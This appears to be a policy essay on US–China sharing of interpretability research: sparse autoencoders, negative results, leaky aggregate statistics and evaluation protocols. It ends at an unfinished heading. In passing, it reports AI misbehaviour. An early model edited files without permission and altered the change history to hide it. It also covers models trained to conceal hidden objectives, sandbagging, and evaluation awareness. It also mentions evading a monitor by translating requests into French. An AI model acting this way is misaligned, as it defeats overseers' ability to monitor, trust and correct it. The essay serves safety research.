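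The small number of people working on interpretability was one argument for openness. Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote the Gemma Scope 2 paper, argued that choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish, since work that would do direct harm if published is usually not worth doing. Another argument was that software improves when many people use it and complain about it. Someone who held this view would accept capabilities being six months further along after five years if by then everyone could look inside their models fairly easily.

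One commenter thought that aligning a network and improving it depend on the same understanding. The commenter imagined a tool that explained AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, so well that a programmer could rewrite it by hand as ordinary code. That level of understanding would probably lead to large gains in capability. The commenter thought much weaker tools were safe to publish, but didn't expect them to help much with alignment either.

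A related argument is that capability is easier to improve than alignment, so any finding that could serve both will mostly serve capability. One reply was that a goal may be easy because there are many ways to reach it, so one more adds little, while a single workable approach to a hard goal may help a great deal. This seems logically right, but neither side had data to show whether it describes AI research.

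In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a position between these. He wanted the field to grow, which secrecy would make harder, and he guessed in 2023 that it was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements before they understood models well enough to make them safe. At that point, he wanted them to stop publishing and share only within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use the insights to advance the frontier. He considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities work private.

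Soares was not writing about rival states, and his network would be hard to extend to them. It depends on members keeping a promise about what they do with an idea, and neither the United States nor China could easily check whether the other had kept it. A finding risky enough to need such a network is a poor candidate for sharing between them.

A commenter on Soares's post suggested that past experience might mislead. Developers have mostly improved models by tinkering, but tinkering becomes more expensive as models grow, so they may start looking to interpretability for ideas. If so, laboratories with less hardware, including Chinese ones under export controls, would probably feel that pressure first.

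By August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford had argued in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the improvements had already arrived. He listed the architectures H3 and BASED as results of the induction head research. His other examples included a 2013 study of image classifiers and work on how transformers track word order, which helped make long prompts possible. His list would be shorter if he didn't count informal analysis of networks as interpretability.

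He also conceded that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o started flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. On this account, the spillovers to capability are better documented than the benefits to safety, which should worry anyone who wants to share these methods to improve safety.

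### Features as training tools

*Qwen-Scope* is newer evidence, because Alibaba's Qwen team used SAEs to change how models train. In its announcement, the team promoted the tools partly for "boosting long-tail capabilities", meaning improving performance on rare kinds of task.

In one experiment, the team looked for features that became more active when a model got stuck repeating itself. It then trained three models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question and learns from their scores. For every question, the team steered one answer towards repetition to give the model a bad example. Endless repetition fell much faster than in ordinary training. The effects on general ability were mixed. The largest model's score on a multilingual school mathematics test rose from 76.6 to 82.4, compared with 77.6 with ordinary training, but its scores for commonsense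 reasoning and following instructions fell by about a point each.

The team had first tried the opposite, steering models towards better answers. This failed because steering was not enough to produce correct multi-step reasoning and could make the text less fluent. Features may be more useful for removing a specific fault than for adding a skill.

In another experiment, the team identified safety-related features that its existing training examples did not activate, and generated new examples that did. Trained on 4,000 of these and 4,000 ordinary examples, the model handled 77.75% of test requests correctly, compared with 71.75% when trained on 8,000 ordinary examples. All of the gain came from harmless requests, which the model wrongly refused 20.5% of the time instead of 34.5%. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often, 24% of the time instead of 22%.

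These results suggest that SAEs are not purely a safety tool. They can help developers repair products, and circuits could guide pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it cheaper to run. But the gains so far are narrow, and a developer needs SAEs for its own model to get them. Alibaba already has those and has published what it did with them, so keeping the same techniques secret in the United States would deny it very little.

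### Know-how for very large models

A state that has a published method may still be unable to run it on a frontier model. McDougall and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's features need a separate table of directions for that layer and for every later one, so the transcoder needs 55 tables for a 10-layer model and 5,050 for a 100-layer model.

To handle the computing demands, Google used software that skips inactive features, so that computation grew roughly in line with the number of layers rather than its square. It also split the tables across many chips and started from finished single-layer SAEs, leaving out features that duplicated ones from earlier layers. Google published these methods, along with settings such as the learning rate, but it released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and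 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, it released tools that span just four selected layers.

A laboratory that has made such tools work on its frontier model also knows which layers are worth studying, how many features are enough, how to store the activations and which attempts failed. Chinese laboratories could not learn this from a paper, so $p$ is lower and $T$ is probably longer than for a published method.

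This knowledge could help with more than interpretability. Training large language models also involves splitting huge tables across chips, and a rival might be able to estimate the secret model's size from memory or storage figures. But Chinese companies already train large models, and OpenMOSS has built its own distributed SAE training system, so they may lack only the details specific to interpretability. There appears to be no published estimate of how much time those details would save.

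Withholding them also has a drawback, because the most capable Chinese models are the ones Americans would most like Chinese developers to inspect properly. The laboratory could reduce the problem by running its system on the largest open-weight model it can find and sharing only what it learns there. That would avoid revealing the structure of its own model, though it would still give away some engineering skill.

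### Answers to the five questions

The two kinds of output come out differently.

| Question | Method demonstrated on an open-weight model | Unpublished know-how for frontier scale |
|---|---|---|
| Is it public, or would the rival soon find it? | Usually | Partly |
| Does it describe one developer's secret model? | No | Possibly its size and structure |
| Can the rival use it without that model? | Yes, on its own models | Yes, on its own models |
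| Does it help capability more than safety? | Usually not, but explanations of architecture might | Unclear, since the engineering has other uses |
| Could it help someone defeat a safeguard? | Sometimes, in models whose parameters they have | Only indirectly |

The fifth question matters even for public methods, because steering can weaken a model's refusals as well as test them. A private exchange adds little to that danger if the steering method is already published, but it could add more if the method is new and especially effective at weakening refusals.

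Methods that are already public can be shared by default. New methods usually can be too, but before sharing them, a laboratory should review any that work mainly by explaining why an architecture performs well or that make refusals easier to remove. Know-how for frontier models belongs in a more cautious category, where someone who understands both the engineering and the secret model decides each case.

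## What do negative results and aggregate findings give away?

Negative results and aggregate findings, such as "this technique failed" or "the average score was 0.62", can help a rival decide where to focus its effort, and they can reveal things about the laboratory that produced them. Unlike a recipe or a trained SAE, they don't include anything the rival can run.

### Three failures from 2025

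The best-known negative results in interpretability are about SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described trying to use SAEs to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. A good detector has to work on tricks that weren't in its training data, and they thought SAEs would help with this. A linear probe uses every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less prone to this.

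They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, text designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. The test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Other prompts only looked harmful, because they asked the model to repeat an alarming text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words.

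The team measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The linear probe got 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not separate even the training prompts well. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to beat it. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

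SAEs did help the team clean its data. One feature seemed to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones, but it was responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences, which kept the linear probe from learning them too, so the SAEs may have contributed to the probe's success.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline made the front page. They also made the tasks harder, with few examples, lopsided data, wrong labels or test prompts unlike the training prompts. For the ordinary tasks, and for those with few examples or lopsided data, they picked the probe that did best on a validation set for each task, and checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the results. With plenty of balanced data, an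 SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes brought no average improvement when examples were few or lopsided either. For wrong labels and unfamiliar prompts, the team compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe, and the linear probe did better on average. One feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

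Their work also shows how easily a weak comparison can make a technique look good. When every probe looked only at the last token of a prompt, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. They won 19.6% of the time when only they could use the whole prompt, and 8.7% once ordinary probes could use it too. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, members of the team recalled that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the two were not fully independent.

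At Stanford, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. A separate language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero anywhere scores zero. Steering that forces a concept into the text but ruins the rest therefore gets a low score.

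| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It subtracts the average activations for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature closed most of the gap in detection but none of the gap in steering. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the SAEs' results on their machine-written labels, which often described single words and missed broader ideas.

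### What has held up in 2026

Newer work supports the doubts about whether SAEs find what a model really represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features they chose, so they knew what an SAE should find. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. Yet all four reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers might otherwise have taken as a sign of success.

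They then trained SAEs on real models and held some parts at or near random values. These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones on the standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. In one version, training could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, so the directions were not wholly random. But if an SAE can pass these tests without learning most of what it is meant to learn, passing them is weak evidence that its features are the model's own.

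The conclusion about steering has changed more. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dropped the machine-written labels and matched features with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in the Stanford benchmark, though less well than a prompt. Some of the improvement may come from their choice of concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Their result shows that an SAE can contain features that steer well, but it may have no good feature for the particular concept a developer needs to steer.

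*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that favourable and unfavourable studies of SAE classifiers need not contradict each other, because they use different features, classifiers and baselines. The safest summary is that SAEs rarely beat simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect, but may still help to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, as Google DeepMind's question marks suggest. A rival that abandoned steering with SAEs after reading the Stanford results in 2025 would have given up too early.

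### What a rival saves

A negative result saves a rival time only if the rival would otherwise have tried the same thing. Let $p$ again be the probability that the rival already has the finding, $q$ the probability that it would otherwise try the failed approach, and $T$ the number of months it would need to discover the failure. Sharing then saves the rival, on average,

$$(1-p)\,q\,T$$

For the SAE results, $p$ is close to 1 because they are public, and researchers in Denmark and Russia have since tested SAEs on the same open-weight models. The results also seem to have redirected less work than one might expect. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its larger set of SAEs, nine months after Smith and colleagues announced that SAE research would get lower priority. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope four months later. Both organisations presumably saw uses for SAEs other than those that had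 failed.

Unpublished failures could save a rival much more. A laboratory that drops an idea after half a year of work has little reason to write a paper about it, so $p$ may be low even when the idea is obvious and $q$ is high.

### Why competitors hide dead ends

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) studies this kind of silence with an economic model of two firms and two lines of research. An earlier version, *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, describes one line as safe and the other as risky because it could be a dead end. A firm that discovers the dead end keeps quiet, because it benefits while its competitor works in the wrong direction.

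Akcigit and Liu find that secrecy causes two kinds of loss. One firm repeats work that the other already knows is fruitless, and firms abandon the risky line of research too early, even though it may lead to the innovation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how silence can cause the early abandonment. A firm thinks the risky line has a 50% chance of working, and its competitor has been pursuing it for a year. If the line works, there is a 60% chance that the competitor would have succeeded by now and announced it. If the line is a dead end, there is a 60% chance that the competitor would have found that out. The firm has heard nothing. When competitors hide their dead ends, silence is certain if the line is dead but only 40% likely if it works, so the probability that it works falls to

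$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

The firm may now give up on a line of research that works. If competitors always announced their dead ends, silence would be 40% likely whether or not the line works, and the firm's estimate would stay at 50%. A practice of announcing dead ends therefore helps the firm even when competitors have none to announce.

The same reasoning favours exchange over one-sided sharing between a leading laboratory and one that follows it. For example, each might have spent six months on a different dead end and have an even chance of trying the other's. If only the leader reports its failure, the follower saves three months on average and narrows the gap by that amount. If both report, each saves three months on average and the gap stays the same. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki note in *Rewarding Failure* that intellectual property law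 rewards successful research but treats failed research as waste, although other firms could learn from it. An exchange would offer a kind of reward for failed research, since each side would receive the other's negative results in return for its own.

A competitor who gains from a rival's mistakes has a motive to lie as well as to stay silent. A laboratory could falsely report that a promising approach had failed, hoping that its rival would drop it. Reports of failure are therefore worth much more if the rival can repeat the experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues worked on open-weight models and published their code, so readers in Beijing or Washington can check their claims.

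Commercial reasons for secrecy also apply less to safety tools than to products, so the case for hiding a failed safety tool is weak. The United States gains nothing if a Chinese developer relies on a monitor that misses half of all jailbreaks, especially if the resulting accident could spread beyond China. An American strategist might still want Chinese researchers to waste time on a useless monitor, but that helps only if those researchers would otherwise have been improving capabilities.

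### Failures that reveal a plan

A report of failure also shows what a laboratory was trying to do. When Smith and colleagues made SAEs a lower priority, they named the subjects they meant to explore next: differences between versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before they answer. A rival could read this as a list of what a leading team considered promising. The disclosure did little harm here, because the team chose to publish it and the subjects concern understanding models rather than making them more capable.

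A private memo might say, "SAE features did not help our unreleased agent to plan further ahead." A rival who read this would learn that the agent exists, that its planning needs work, and that the laboratory had hoped to improve it with interpretability, all of which may be more valuable than the negative result itself.

Negative results can also reveal, by elimination, which approach works. If a rival knows of three possible ways to solve a problem, exactly one of which works, and each takes four months to try, it needs eight months on average to find the right one. If it learns that two of them fail, it needs only four. A laboratory that publishes a string of failures and then stops publishing may unintentionally reveal which approach succeeded.

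Failures of safeguards need separate treatment. The "living room" feature was harmless, but suppose a company's live monitor for weapons questions had the same fault and did not respond to French. Anyone who read a report of that failure could evade the monitor by translating their request. The developer should fix such a fault before disclosing it outside the company, or describe it only in general terms ("features may not transfer between languages").

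These examples suggest that a write-up of a failure for a rival should include the technique, the test and the numbers, so that the other side can avoid repeating it. The write-up can usually leave out why the technique was tried, what product it was meant for and what plans followed.

### How averages give away single results

Many aggregate findings reveal nothing secret. The 7–9% that Korznikov and colleagues reported comes from artificial data, and the Stanford scores are averages for two models that anyone can download. Aggregate findings about secret models are harder to judge.

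System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, are an obvious place for such figures. To take an invented example, a developer might report that in 62% of test runs, a probe found signs that the model internally represented the situation as a test. This would be a good figure to share from the memo about a model that behaves more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test. Chinese testers would learn that their own results may be too favourable and that they should check, without learning the probe's weights, its layer or the phrases that trigger it.

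A rival state would also learn from the figure that the laboratory has a probe it trusts on its best model, and that the model's good behaviour in tests proves less than it seems to.

The greater danger comes from releasing several averages that overlap. Say the 62% is an average over ten test suites, which are sets of prompts on different subjects, and each suite counts equally. A few months later, the laboratory gives a conference talk about the same model. It leaves out the suite on network intrusion because that is too sensitive, and reports an average of 0.60 for the other nine. Each figure looks harmless. But the ten scores add up to 6.2 and the nine add up to 5.4, so the missing suite scored

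$$10 \times 0.62 - 9 \times 0.60 = 0.80$$

Because the laboratory left out the suite's score, anyone who has both figures now knows that the model represented the intrusion prompts as tests 80% of the time. That casts doubt on anything the laboratory has said about how safely the model behaves in such tests.

This can happen without a mistake in either document, and the second figure can come from outside the laboratory. An outsider can measure some scores, such as how often a model refuses a request, in a chat window. If nine of the ten suites are public, a rival can run them itself and subtract the results from the published total to get the score for the secret one.

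### Rounding, ranges, delay and noise

Rounding hides the missing score only if it is coarse. If the laboratory had rounded both averages in the calculation above to two decimal places, instead of giving exact figures, a reader could still work out that the missing score was high, somewhere between 0.705 and 0.895. Rounded to one decimal place, both averages become 0.6 and the missing score could be anything from 0 to 1. But the reader then can't distinguish a model at 0.56 from one at 0.64, and may miss a real change between versions.

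A laboratory can also publish a range, such as "between half and three quarters". This works like coarse rounding, except that the laboratory can choose boundaries that matter for a decision. If testers should re-examine their results once a model represents most runs as tests, "more than half" is enough for them. But the range would hide a rise from 0.52 to 0.74. The laboratory must also give the range for the average and not for the individual suites, because "our suites scored between 0.41 and 0.80" discloses the lowest and highest of the ten scores exactly.

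A rival can still do the arithmetic after a delay, but the answer is less useful because it describes a model that the laboratory has replaced. Thurnherr's scheme for safety institutes similarly relaxes the restrictions on test results after a model's release. A late warning may be worth little to the reader, whose own models could have the same fault today. Delay also doesn't protect the laboratory if its newer model has inherited the fault.

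The remaining option is to add a small random number to every average before releasing it. Suppose these numbers are typically about 0.02 in size, or more precisely that they have a standard deviation of 0.02. An honest reader of one average loses little. Someone who tries to subtract two averages multiplies the noise in one by ten and in the other by nine, so the error in the missing score has a standard deviation of

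$$0.02 \times \sqrt{10^2 + 9^2} \approx 0.27$$

That makes the result nearly useless. But the protection weakens if the laboratory adds the same random number to both averages, because most of it cancels and the error in the missing score is only about 0.02. It also weakens if the laboratory answers the same question a hundred times with fresh noise, because a rival can average the answers and reduce the error to about 0.03. The noise affects honest readers too, who would find it hard to tell an improvement of 0.03 between two models from chance.

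Noise also causes a problem between states that distrust each other, because the side that receives a surprising figure can't tell whether it is noise or a lie. If the laboratory gives a range instead, an inspection could later show whether the true figure fell inside it. A wide range therefore seems best for warnings such as the one about test runs. Noise is better suited to a long series of detailed statistics, as long as the laboratory says how much it has added.

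### What to share, and after which checks

Judged by the five questions, negative results are mostly safe to share. Other researchers often find the same failures in time, though learning of an unpublished one can save a rival months. If the laboratory has reproduced the failure on an open-weight model, it can report it without describing a secret model, and the rival can use the lesson in its own research immediately. Whether the report helps capability more than safety depends on what the failed technique was for. The report could also help someone defeat a safeguard if that safeguard is in use. Governments can share failures of safety tools by default, preferably as part of a trade. They should withhold failed attempts to improve capability, and should withhold gaps in a live safeguard until the developer has closed them.

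Laboratories can freely share aggregate findings about open-weight models or artificial data. Findings about a secret model are riskier on the first two questions, because a rival usually can't obtain them on its own and they describe one developer's system, but they are safer on the other three. Without the model, a rival can use such a figure only as a warning or as a hint about the developer, and an average doesn't show how to improve a model or get around its safeguards. A laboratory can usually share these findings as ranges after comparing each new figure with everything it has already released. For that comparison, one office has to keep a complete list of what has been released, including figures from talks, papers and system cards.

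## Can evaluation protocols be shared without helping a rival raise capabilities?

A figure such as "more than half of test runs" means little to someone who doesn't know how the laboratory measured it. An evaluation protocol is the written procedure for producing such a figure, and Bessent expected the two governments to exchange practices of this sort. In interpretability, evaluation protocols cover three activities with different risks. A tool benchmark scores an interpretability tool, such as an SAE. An auditing exercise tests whether people or AI agents can find a flaw that someone has planted in a model. A white-box evaluation examines a real model, usually before its release.

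### Benchmarks for interpretability tools

Nobody knows which features a language model has, so researchers can't check an SAE against a list of right answers. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses eight indirect measures. One tests the machine-written labels by giving a language model a feature's label and a mixture of new passages, then having it predict which passages activate the feature. Another, RAVEL, tests whether an SAE separates related facts. Researchers replace some of the values of the features active on the word "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and let the model continue writing. With a good SAE, they can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still writes that people there speak French.

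Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse than others on the traditional measures, which reward accurate reconstruction with few active features. But it was much better at separating concepts, and its advantage grew with SAE size. Developers who relied on the traditional measures alone might have rejected it.

These scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the measures five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The measure that tests whether removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts intact averaged 0.094 at one setting, where two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. At another setting, the score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The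 most reliable measure used the 113 probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues and could detect differences of 0.008 or less, but separating variants of the same design was difficult even with that measure.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods that find circuits. One of its tasks is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. A circuit-finding method picks out the parts of the model that it identifies as responsible. The evaluators then replace the activations everywhere else with activations from a similar prompt that has a different answer. If the circuit is right, the model should still prefer Mary. Let $m$ be the strength of that preference. The circuit's faithfulness is

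$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that the evaluators have replaced all the activations. If the preference is 5 in the whole model, 1 with everything replaced and 4 with only the circuit intact, then $f$ is 0.75. The benchmark combines the results for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so a method can't win just by including nearly everything.

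### Exercises with planted flaws

A tool can score well on a benchmark and still not help anyone find a problem. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). However, the result doesn't isolate the value of interpretability. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) notes that teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data, so the data may explain part of the difference.

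People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, which let them run the exercise thousands of times. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit to the behaviour. There were 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour and training methods.

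The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model and usually had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts and didn't need access to the model's internals.

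White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. In one case, the agent discovered a model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 without it. In another, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent didn't work out that the model was faking solutions to programming problems. A rival that received the tool but had no experience using it might do no better.

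### White-box sections of system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, includes a section on "white-box analyses of model internals". According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and monitored activations on many transcripts from reinforcement learning. It also estimated which features most influenced the model's behaviour by calculating how the output would change if a feature became slightly more or less active. It examined features with labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

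During internal testing, an early version of the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the change history to hide the edits. The newsletter kenhuangus reports that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. In this case, the features mostly confirmed what the model's actions already suggested.

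White-box evidence matters more when a model's behaviour gives no sign of a problem. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides an objective throughout a test gives the same answers as a model with no hidden objective. Models also increasingly recognise tests. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 often showed awareness of being evaluated, sometimes without saying so. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, that model behaved more deceptively.

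These methods are becoming routine at Anthropic. In the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company still described its use of SAE features and circuit maps on that model as an experiment. Chinese developers can read Anthropic's system cards and try the same approach on their own models. A private exchange would therefore mainly cover what the cards leave out, such as how Anthropic chose the layer or decided which features to trust.

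### Measuring and eliciting

Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluations are unlikely to advance AI directly, because they assess a system without improving it. But they identify two ways an evaluation method could help a rival. One is elicitation, or drawing the best performance out of a model during a test. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now receive this instruction by default. The other is a quantitative target. A developer that wants a dangerous capability can use evaluation scores to see which changes strengthen that capability.

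A shared target has already sped up progress in interpretability. Researchers competed on the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues later in 2025, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that some found better circuits by combining several techniques and filtering out components with unstable effects. Others made substantial progress in locating concepts. These were improvements in interpretability tools. A Chinese team that scores higher on one of these benchmarks has a better SAE or circuit finder, not a better language model. Alibaba's experiments show that a developer can use SAEs to repair particular faults in a model, so there is some benefit to capability, but it is several steps removed from the scoring rule.

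A protocol for detecting a model's emerging abilities would deserve more caution than a benchmark for SAEs. Sharkey and colleagues include predicting when a model will learn specific abilities among the field's goals. Suppose a probe could detect growing hacking skill before it showed in the model's answers. A regulator could use it as an early warning, but a developer could use it to compare training runs after a week and continue only the most promising one.

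Some procedures for uncovering what a model conceals would help a rival raise capabilities, and others would not. Most of the behaviours in AuditBench are dispositions, such as flattery. A developer that discovers one can remove it, which makes the model more trustworthy but no more skilled. But a sandbagging model deliberately performs below its ability, so a tester who overcomes this gets the ability as well as a measurement of it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which access to a model's answers alone was not enough to identify sandbagging models. White-box methods could therefore be especially useful for detecting sandbagging.

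In an invented example, a model solves 40 of 100 programming tasks when testers only prompt it, and 60 when they also change its activations in a certain way. A safety tester needs to know that the model can solve 60. Sharing the scoring rule alone teaches a rival only how to count solved tasks, but if the laboratory also shares the intervention, and the rival's model has a similar unused ability, that model may solve 20 more tasks without further training. The gain can't exceed what the rival's model has already learned, and there may be none if it was already performing as well as it could.

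Current techniques seem far from reliably providing such a gain. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. This result concerns dispositions rather than skills, so it doesn't rule out better elicitation of skills, but it suggests that most of the risk lies in future, unpublished techniques.

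### Training against a known test

The opposite worry is that sharing a test will ruin it, because a developer may train its model to pass without fixing the problem. AuditBench gives some idea of how much harder this could make an auditor's work. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had stronger training in concealment, but it had also learned its behaviours in a different way, so concealment explains only part of the difference. White-box tools also became less useful, even though the researchers had trained these models only to withstand questioning.

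If Chinese developers trained their models against a shared test, they might overestimate how safe those models are, and American testers might lose a way of judging them. The test would still work on an American model that had never trained on it. But if the test became public, its questions could end up in any developer's training data. Bucknall and colleagues note that overlap between training data and test data can inflate scores.

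A developer that uses white-box tests to monitor activations during training might also be tempted to reward the model for low scores. The model might then change how it represents deception without becoming less deceptive, and the monitor would stop working. A shared protocol can require that developers use the scores only for testing, but this rule would be hard to enforce.

### The procedure, the items and the pass mark

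A laboratory can reduce both risks by sharing only part of a protocol. One part is the procedure, which is the sequence of steps, such as collecting honest and deceptive answers, training a probe on the activations and counting how many new answers it flags. The other parts are the items, which are the particular prompts, and the pass mark, which is the result a model must achieve.

Most of the safety benefit comes from the procedure, because a rival can apply it to its own models with its own prompts. The procedure also usually stays useful after it is disclosed. Mueller and colleagues publish their scoring rules, training examples and one test set, but keep a second test set private. For the task about Mary and John, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

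Two sets of items also make it easier to notice when someone has trained on the test. If a model passes 95% of the shared items but only 70% of new ones of similar difficulty, the shared items have probably influenced its training. A government could give a rival a few sample items and keep the rest. It should be stricter about sharing items that draw on expert knowledge of weapons or hacking. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. These might eventually let one side test the other's model without handing over the questions.

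An evaluation procedure should be shared with its error rates, because a pass mark is hard to interpret without them. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 100 of a model's 100,000 answers were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag 999 honest ones. If a model passed only when the probe flagged nothing, every model would fail, including a perfectly honest one.

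The laboratory's own pass mark is more revealing. If a rival knows that the laboratory releases a model only when the probe flags fewer than 1,200 answers in 100,000, each release shows that the model scored below that limit. A delay might suggest that a model had failed. Knowing the pass mark does little for the rival's safety, because a threshold that suits one model's activations may not suit another's. The two sides could instead negotiate a common standard, such as a maximum rate of missed deception, and let each laboratory work out its own threshold.

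### What to share and what to hold back

Benchmarks and auditing exercises are the easiest cases when judging whether a rival already has a finding, because the main ones are public. Sheshadri and colleagues even released versions of their planted flaws in Qwen 3 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. These benchmarks and exercises don't describe any secret model, and a rival can use them on its own systems. They do little to raise capabilities, and they threaten safeguards only if they expose a weakness in a monitor that a company is using. Governments can therefore share them by default. They could also hold a joint exercise in which each side plants flaws in an open-weight model for the other to find. Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk in developing test data jointly, but more in joint testing that gives a rival privileged access to models and evaluation systems.

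A white-box evaluation of a frontier model reveals details of that model, because the layers, feature labels and thresholds it uses all come from there. As with other methods, the laboratory can usually share a version written for an open-weight model instead. The rival can then test its own models, but outsiders can't verify its reports without access to those models' internals. Seth and Sankarapu propose expanding the voluntary access that some outside testers already have to include probes and comparisons of models before and after training. Rival governments are unlikely to grant each other such access soon.

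Laboratories should withhold the items of any test still in use and review elicitation techniques individually. Techniques that expose hidden dispositions are usually safe to share, but one that recovers skills a model has withheld may raise a rival's capabilities and, on an open-weight model, could also help criminals get past refusals. Keeping such a technique secret is also risky, because a Chinese developer whose tests show a model solving 40 tasks, when it can actually solve 60, may release it in the mistaken belief that it is harmless. A warning that ordinary tests underestimate some models, with a rough range for the error, would give that developer a reason to test more thoroughly without revealing the technique.

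## Does a list of safety-related features weaken the safeguards it describes?

Anthropic monitored features in Claude Mythos Preview with labels such as "security bypass". Someone first has to find such features among the many in a dictionary. The resulting safety-feature taxonomy can help a developer monitor its own model, but other people who read it might learn what the developer watches for and try to avoid it.

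### How researchers make the list

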